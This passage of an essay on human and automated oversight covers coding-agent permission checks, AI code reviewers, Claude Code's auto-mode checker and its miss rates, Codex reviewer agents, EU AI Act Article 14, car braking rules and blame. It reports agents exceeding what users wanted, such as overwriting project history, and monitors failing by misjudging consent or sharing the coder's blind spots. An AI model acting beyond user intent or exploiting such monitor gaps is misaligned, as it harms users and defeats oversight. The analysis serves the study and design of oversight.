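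| Bad agent, inattentive user | 20% | 15% | 0% | 97% |
| Perfect agent, fussy user | 0% | – | 3% | 97% |

The approval rate becomes even less informative as agents improve. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a supervisor who judges every request correctly approves 99.9% of them, which is almost the same rate as a supervisor who approves everything without reading it.

In Codex, OpenAI replaced many of the user's approvals with a second AI agent that reviews risky actions. OpenAI says this agent approves around 99% of them, which can't be explained by boredom. Any reviewer would be expected to have a high approval rate when most requests are harmless. The 99% and the 97% aren't directly comparable, though, because the two products send different actions for review.

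Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to judge. Even this rate doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch, because they may reject a good plan after deciding to build something else. To measure how well people catch errors, researchers need to know which requests are bad, and the simplest way is to plant bad ones themselves.

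### How many planted errors people catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, a pattern that resembles the vigilance decrement. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

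Anthropic was testing a feature that it then made the default, and the testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. They might also do worse, since many have approved thousands of harmless requests over months. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to ordinary use, but even tripling it would leave most of the dangerous commands uncaught.

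Code that runs but does the wrong thing is harder to catch than a dangerous command, which is visible in the request. *Looks Fine to Me* tested this with 36 people who each used an agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

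| What happened in the 71 tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| They tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Their test produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects in other ways, one by reading the code.)

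People missed errors more often because they checked the wrong thing than because they were lazy. They made some extra check in all but six of the tasks. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, the person had to suspect a problem with refunds.

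Confidence was not a reliable sign that a person had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained and the person had rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in the programming language made more difference: beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that skill at supervising agents cannot make up for being unable to program.

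People improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Visible failures may also have briefly made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so this evidence is weak.

The 39% isn't a general human catch rate either. Detection varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which ought to have made people suspicious. The tasks were also much smaller than a real project.

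A clearer display doesn't necessarily make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with large effects when they had to read a long list of the agent's steps. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. Saving time is a benefit, but the extra confidence could lead people to check less next time.

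Tests with planted errors can't show how well people supervise AI in long, real projects. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) logged the errors in three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents the study calls "cogs". These shares don't measure how many errors the person would have caught alone, because another agent could find an error first. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. A person who catches few errors may still be worth having if the agents would all miss those errors.

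### When the AI reviews the code

In the reverse arrangement, an AI reviewer comments on a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared body of code. By 2024, OpenAI had trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in AI-written code. OpenAI's current reviewer can also search the whole codebase and run the code. ZenML (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

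That is similar to the 48% of safety-net alerts that German radiologists accepted. It doesn't measure the share of comments that were right, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment about something trivial or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI deliberately accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that flags too much. The designers of Auto GCAS made a similar choice for pilots.

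Adding an AI reviewer can make code review worse. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, summarises a study in which reviews by a person with one AI assistant took longer than reviews by people alone. *Code smells*, signs of poor structure that make code hard to maintain, appeared in 69 to 76% of human-only reviews and 78 to 94% of those involving AI. The AI may not have caused the difference, since teams could be using it on larger or messier changes. A code smell also isn't a bug. Still, an AI reviewer gives the human reviewer more to read, and someone has to deal with its false alarms.

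Much of the code that AI reviewers now check was written by other AI systems. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI built its reviewer because the growing volume of such code soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly. When AI does both the work and the monitoring, the main worry is that the two systems share the same errors. A second post by Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes GitHub data in which AI reviewers left fewer comments on code from the same product's agent. The reviewers may have missed mistakes they would make themselves, or the code may have suited them better. Planting the same bugs in code from different agents would help show which explanation is right. Meanwhile, a team that can choose its reviewer should probably pick one built on a different company's model from the coding agent's.

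### What programmers learn with AI help

Supervisors need to understand code to catch mistakes in it, and using AI may keep them from gaining that understanding. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study connected with Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

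The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores differed most on debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

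Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
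| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. They remained the actors and used the assistant as a reference. But the two highest scorers had let the AI write the code, so writing it oneself can't be the only way to learn. The better groups all worked to understand the code. The lowest scores were among people who asked the AI to check their work and relied on it to solve the problem for them, even though asking for checks resembles a guardian arrangement.

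These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. The ones who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The overall gap is stronger evidence because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who had AI. They expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does.

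Longer studies of whether programmers keep their skills will be hard to run, because few programmers will give up AI for a year. Some participants wouldn't give it up even for an hour in a paid experiment. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did despite explicit warnings.

### How far the comparison with driving holds

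A coding agent can pause before a risky command until its supervisor is available, whereas a driver who notices a hazard late gets no extra time to react. Programmers can also try the code on a copy of the data, and version control, which stores earlier versions of every file, lets them reverse most edits. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. This is a good reason to let agents act first and have people review the result, although at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones.

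But removing the time pressure doesn't make the work interesting. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors could choose when to do it and had to comment on only five conversations a week. They found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference. An earlier workshop study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), gave people 20 minutes to check many AI-marked tests. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

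Keeping the person as the actor also slows programming more than driving. A car with a guardian gets its driver to work as quickly as one that drives itself, but a programmer who writes everything by hand gives up most of the agent's speed. Suppose a feature takes eight hours to write by hand, while an agent writes it in half an hour and a careful review takes two hours. Writing by hand with an AI reviewer then takes at least eight hours of the programmer's time, while supervising the agent takes two.

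An agent working at that pace produces 16 features in an eight-hour day, which would take 32 hours to review carefully. One supervisor could properly check only a quarter of them in that day. Making the agent faster doesn't help unless review gets faster too, and it tempts the supervisor to read less. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that insists on hand-written code has to compete with others that don't.

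Supervisors may also not know enough to recognize a mistake. Nearly any driver can tell that a car is about to hit something, but a programmer may look at an error in an unfamiliar library and not notice it. This is another case of Bainbridge's "impossible task." When people write the code themselves, at least one person has usually had to think through each part. This is a strong argument for writing by hand, but teams give up more by doing so as agents improve. Writing by hand makes most sense when a failure would be serious and someone will have to maintain the code for years, and little sense for a demo that a team will throw away next week.

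Developers seem aware of the risks of using coding agents. *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting how much freedom an agent has, began with a survey of 21 experienced users of these agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Yet few wanted constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

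### Asking the person less often

*Selective escalation* means sending only some of an agent's decisions to a person. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on several plans since August 2026, works this way. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project freely, since people can review and reverse those edits. A language model automatically checks most other actions, such as running commands. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

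The checker has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about the actions the first flags, and it cut false blocks to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found these cases through employees refusing an action or someone flagging it later.

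Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At these rates, the checker would miss about two dangerous actions and block 40 harmless ones. People who catch 13.6% of dangerous actions would miss about nine. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate tests. False blocks matter much less here than in an aircraft, because the agent usually just has to make one more attempt. In the comparison formula, *g* is therefore close to zero, and the checker can safely intervene far more readily than MCAS could.

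In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Robots that guess which object someone is reaching for have the same difficulty, because only the person knows the goal. People are poor at spotting danger after reviewing many requests in a day, but they still know best what they meant. When a system escalates a decision to the user, it should therefore ask "Did you want the history overwritten?" and not just whether to run a line of code.

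Evidence from everyday use tentatively favours auto mode. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the safety systems may not have flagged both kinds of session equally often. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent is changing important live systems.

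OpenAI's Codex runs its agent inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. When the agent needs to cross those limits, a separate reviewer agent can decide instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present this as a middle way between constant requests and no approval at all. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. That spares users a lot of interruptions, but the figure doesn't measure how well the system chooses when to interrupt them.

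*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors, which must decide before each irreversible action whether to let an agent proceed or replace the action with another. The supervisor can intervene only once in a run. It loses credit for letting the agent make a mistake, and also for breaking a run that would have succeeded. A good test of escalation has to count both kinds of mistake, because a supervisor that blocked everything would score very well on catch rate alone.

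### Automated review before human review

Teams can also have an AI review the code before a person sees it. The person then has fewer bugs to find, but those bugs are likely to be harder to catch. Suppose an agent's code contains 100 bugs, an AI reviewer catches 60, and a person working alone would catch 40. If the two made unrelated mistakes, the person would catch 16 of the 40 bugs the AI missed, leaving 24. If the person catches only 20% of those 40 because they are harder, 32 remain.

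Anthropic's test of dangerous commands shows how large this effect can be. Its checker missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%. They refused almost 15% of the commands that the checker blocked. Using both would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who knew that the checker had already removed the easy cases might read the rest more carefully, or might assume that it had caught everything. The experiment tested the people and the checker separately, so it doesn't show which would happen.

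### Proof instead of watching

With a *machine-checked proof*, nobody has to watch the agent write the code or read the result. Someone first writes a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. The agent then supplies the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof can cover all possible inputs.

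For the billing task in *Looks Fine to Me*, the specification could require that, for any list of transactions, the balance equals the approved charges minus the refunds. Code that ignored refunds would have no valid proof, however convincing it looked. The proof checker would reject every failed attempt, so nobody would have to review them. The agent's speed and its use of unfamiliar methods would no longer be problems for the supervisor.

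The person still has to get the specification right. If it required only that the balance never exceed the total of approved charges, the faulty code would pass with a valid proof. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed imagined a similar division of work, in which people would take full responsibility for the tests and never look at the code. Proofs are a firmer basis for this than tests, which always leave some inputs untried. A specification can also be much shorter than the program, which makes it realistic again for a person to read it carefully.

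Proof suits some software much better than other software because it requires a mathematical definition of what the program must do. It is fairly easy to define what a sorting routine or a payment calculation must do, but very hard to define what makes a website pleasant. A proof about the finished code also does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong database while writing it. Agents that can act on live systems therefore still need limits on what they may do, even if all their code comes with a proof.

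## Laws that require human oversight, and laws that require machines to intervene

Programmers can usually choose whether to supervise an AI or have it check their work, but legislators have already made that choice in some other fields. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems that could do serious harm, while vehicle safety rules in the EU and the United States require a machine that brakes when the driver fails to. The vehicle rules set tests that the machine must pass, but the AI Act sets no comparable test for the person overseeing the AI.

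### What Article 14 requires

The oversight rules in Article 14 apply to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

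The table lists what overseers must be able to do, with invented examples for software that ranks job applicants.

| Article 14 requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know which kinds of CV it ranks badly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank may sway their own judgement |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a percentile |
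| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it | Interview someone it ranked last |
| Intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar | Suspend it before it rejects more people |

Providers must enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". The guide *EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains that a separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But nobody has to show that overseers catch any particular share of errors, so a company could meet all these requirements and still have overseers who miss most of the system's mistakes.

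The clause on automation bias is especially weak because people can know about a bias and still have it. Classroom training about the car's limits didn't stop drivers on the Volvo test track from trusting it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system well enough. A regulator could instead plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

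Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with a second operator in a test car, the extra check adds little if the second person agrees with the first without checking, or if both make the same mistake because two faces look alike.

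EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, border control, migration and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Yet police work provides some of the clearest evidence that such checks are needed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

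Article 14 can also apply to guardians. For example, if software that checks mammograms counts as high-risk, a radiologist must be able to reject its alerts. The article then protects people from a machine's false interventions in their work, in addition to requiring human oversight of machines that act.

### When the oversight duties begin

Article 14's duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, but National Law Review reports that the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, sets 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

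Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

The same regulation softened employers' general duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so they now only have to take measures that support such learning. It also removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly, and the EU must write equivalent requirements into its machinery rules by August 2028. Cars are largely outside Article 14 too, because the EU regulates them through vehicle safety law.

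### Guardians that carmakers must install

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars and vans to have several systems that monitor the driver or intervene, including automatic emergency braking. The US equivalent for emergency braking is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127.

| Required system | Where | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for vehicles and obstacles ahead | EU | New models from July 2022, all new cars from July 2024 |
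| Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists | EU | New models from July 2024, all new cars from July 2026 |
| Intelligent speed assistance | EU | New models from July 2022, all new cars from July 2024 |
| Emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians, with collision warnings | US | All new light vehicles from September 2029 |

The US standard for automatic braking is stricter than the EU's. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, although the driver also brakes in the fastest tests. It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in the dark. The EU relies on a United Nations standard. In that standard's basic test with a stationary car, the approaching car must avoid a collision only at speeds up to about 40 km/h (25 mph). Between that speed and 60 km/h (37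 mph), it must slow down but may still hit the stationary car.

The US standard also includes tests for false interventions. The car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, and must not brake hard for either. These two tests stop a carmaker from meeting the standard with a system that brakes for everything, but they can't show how often a car will brake needlessly over years of driving.

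The US requirement may still be delayed. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) amended the standard to clarify the warning signals and correct a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. NHTSA (2025) postponed the amendments' effective date in a notice with the same title. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the US transport department told a court in March 2026 that it was drafting a proposal to give carmakers two more years. A legal challenge to the standard is on hold, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the department changes it.

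Intelligent speed assistance reads road signs, usually with help from a digital map, and responds when the driver exceeds the limit. Carmakers can choose a sound, a vibration, resistance from the accelerator pedal or a gradual cut in engine power. The driver can override any of these by pressing the pedal harder, and can switch the system off until the next time the car starts.

This gives speed assistance much less power than emergency braking, which makes sense. To pass the EU's approval test, speed assistance has to identify the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven, so it can pass while misjudging the limit on one mile in ten. A system with that error rate shouldn't be able to overrule the driver, especially as slowing suddenly on a motorway is dangerous. The case for requiring emergency braking is also stronger because it has roughly halved front-to-rear crashes on real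 roads, while a speed warning that drivers can silence on every trip may achieve far less.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a bad system look safe. He examined 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Typical examples are algorithms that score a defendant's risk of being arrested again or a child's risk of being abused.

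Some of the rules restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can avoid these rules by having an official click to approve each decision. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often used this discretion to detain people the software recommended releasing, and that they were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Seven of the documents go further and call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning to officials is a common suggestion, yet in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

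In Green's view, the promise of oversight then lets agencies adopt software that they should have fixed or rejected. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing, partly because judges were free to disregard them. If an official makes a mistake, the public may blame that official rather than the agency leaders who chose the software.

Some European guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign that oversight is real. This can backfire when the algorithm is accurate. If it is wrong in 1% of cases and officials override it in 5%, at least four out of five overrides must be mistakes. Green recommends improving an algorithm that needs that many corrections, or no longer using it.

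He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. But some evidence can come only from real use, so a workable version would probably need to allow small trials.

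Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is strongest for predictions like these. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released, and so has little chance to learn from mistakes. A supervisor can learn much more easily from a program that crashes or a car that drifts out of its lane. Green also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence supports testing oversight before relying on it, but doesn't show that all oversight must fail.

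### What overseers need

One reply to Green is that oversight often fails because organisations give overseers an impossible job. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, sets out what would make the job possible. Most of its conditions require overseers to understand the situation well enough to recognise a problem, to have the permission, practical means and time to intervene, and to be willing to act even when their employer rewards speed.

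These conditions help explain several failures. The Lion Air pilots could cut the power to MCAS but didn't know it existed. Clinicians in Nairobi had the time and authority to act on alerts, and did so more often after managers started coaching them. All four conditions also have to be met at once. If each were met independently in 90% of cases, all four would be met in only about 66%.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct one patient's report, a safety officer might look for patterns across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the software retrained. This answers part of Green's criticism well, because the radiologist is no longer the only check. Periodic review also avoids much of the vigilance problem. But it can't undo harm already done, so it suits slow, repeated errors better than emergencies, such as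 a car about to hit someone.

More overseers can also mean that nobody feels responsible. When the researchers applied their template to hiring, they found this risk in an arrangement with two official overseers. The two-person check in Article 14 could have the same problem if each checker assumes the other will be careful.

The framework is a design guide. Its trials in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis tested whether the template was useful, but not whether overseers caught more errors. According to the framework, people may be unable to oversee some systems in real time, particularly those made up of many interacting agents. It suggests setting limits on those systems before they start.

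### A gate or a switch

Laws and companies often say that a person is "in the loop" without specifying what happens if that person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) centers on this question. It calls the person a gate if the system can't produce a decision without them, and a switch if the system goes ahead by default and the person can only stop or change the result.

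A bank clerk who must sign every loan is a gate, while one who has an hour to veto loans that the software has approved is a switch. An influential scale of automation places these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, which implies that the second gives the machine only slightly more authority. Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind, because a loan now goes through if the clerk does nothing.

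Baum and Laux use the distinction between gates and switches to compare two European laws. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based "solely on automated processing". Many people read this as requiring a gate, but an official could satisfy that requirement by approving everything without reading it. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a switch, operated by someone who is prepared to use it. They conclude that a good switch can protect people better than a gate operated carelessly.

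Gates still have an advantage over switches if the clerk falls ill, because a gate holds up the loans while a switch lets them all through. A gate therefore seems better when delay does little harm and a wrong decision is hard to reverse, as long as there are few enough cases for the clerk to read. The two laws also differ less in practice, because European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement doesn't count under the GDPR.

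Baum and Laux write about people, but their terms also describe a guardian arrangement with the roles reversed. The driver is the gate, since the car won't move without one, and emergency braking is the switch. In a self-driving car, emergency braking happens too fast for a person to correct, but a person can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes, perhaps within legal limits. Baum and Laux count this as a form of human control if the person can watch how the system behaves and revise the settings.

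One person can hold two oversight roles. For example, a doctor who has to approve an AI's diagnosis before treatment can start may also be responsible for spotting faults in the AI. Baum and Laux warn that people who take part in a process find it harder to judge it from outside, and they suggest adding an independent reviewer.

### Why supervisors get the blame

People who read about a crash judge a machine differently when a human is involved. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read invented stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some, a person drove and a machine could step in, as with Toyota's Guardian. In others, the roles were reversed, as with Tesla's Autopilot. Participants rated how much each party was to blame and how much it had caused the death, on a scale up to 100.

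| Who was driving | Who failed to step in | Average rating for the car and its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Nobody else could | 75.6 |
| Machine | Person | 59.5 |
| Person | Machine | 48.5 |

Having a person present reduced the machine's share of the blame in both arrangements. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the person about 17 points more than the machine, whichever one was driving.

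*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* tested whether people make allowances for a driver who could hardly have responded. Its 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly signalled for the driver to take over. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash but didn't blame them any less or shift blame to the manufacturer. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as those who had chosen to use the car's entertainment system. It is reasonable to blame a driver who decides to read the news, but much less fair to blame one who daydreams, since the vigilance decrement affects even people who are trying to concentrate.

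People can get more of the blame for an AI's mistake when it has an override, even if nobody could have used it in time. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found this in a series of experiments. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic. They blamed the owner more when the car had a manual mode that the owner had chosen not to use. They still assigned more liability to the manufacturer than to the owner, but the manufacturer's share was smaller than when the car had no manual mode. Stories about a robot surgeon, an AI that read X-rays and an AI that picked shares produced similar results.

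Article 14 requires a way to override or halt high-risk AI, so it could have this effect on overseers. An employer might cite the stop button to blame the overseer for an accident, even if the overseer had only half a second to press it. In these experiments, members of the public responded to short stories, whereas a court would hear much more evidence. But Awad and colleagues argue that juries may share this bias, so regulators should set safety standards for these cars instead of leaving them to lawsuits.

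Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses the Tempe crash as an example, since prosecutors charged the operator while Uber settled with the victim's family. The example only partly fits because the operator was watching television, so the failure can't be blamed only on the difficulty of the job.

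Htin tries to work out who should be responsible with a formula that US courts use for negligence. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when:

Cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

A 1% chance of a $5 million loss is an expected loss of $50,000, so leaving out a $10,000 alarm that would have prevented it is negligent. But if a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, checking its output by eye may be impossible at any cost. The developer and the hospital are in a better position to prevent the harm, by testing the software, displaying its uncertainty and training staff on its failures. Htin would make them legally responsible for doing so.

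### When a guardian wrongly overrides someone

The public mostly blames a guardian that takes over from a person who was right. In Awad and colleagues' stories, a second driver, human or machine, sometimes overrode a correct decision and swerved into a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the second driver, with no reliable difference between people and machines.

The law often supports the same conclusion, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be a defective product. After MCAS repeatedly overrode the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the victims' families. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, should make such claims easier. If an AI system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that a defect caused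 the harm, a court can presume that it did once the victim has shown that this is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

EU rules require that drivers be able to override emergency braking, so in these cases a manufacturer could argue that the driver should have done so. Courts should ask whether the driver knew how to override the braking and had time to do it, which are the same conditions a human overseer needs. If another car hits from behind after one second of braking, the driver will rarely have had time.

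Blame may also lead companies to build machines that intervene too rarely. In Awad and colleagues' first study, a machine that wrongly intervened got a blame rating of roughly 83, compared with 53 for one that failed to step in when a person was driving badly. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to tolerate many missed errors to avoid one false intervention. The US braking standard limits this by requiring cars to pass tests for both missed and false interventions. Without a similar minimum for software that checks doctors' decisions, its makers have more freedom to choose which errors it will miss.

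Doctors face the opposite pressure, because rejecting an alert leaves a record. A doctor who wrongly rejects good advice may have to explain it in court, while correctly rejecting bad advice will probably go unnoticed. Following the software could therefore be safest for the doctor, even when its advice seems wrong. Writing a brief reason for each rejection would protect doctors too, if hospitals judged them on whether that reason was sound at the time.
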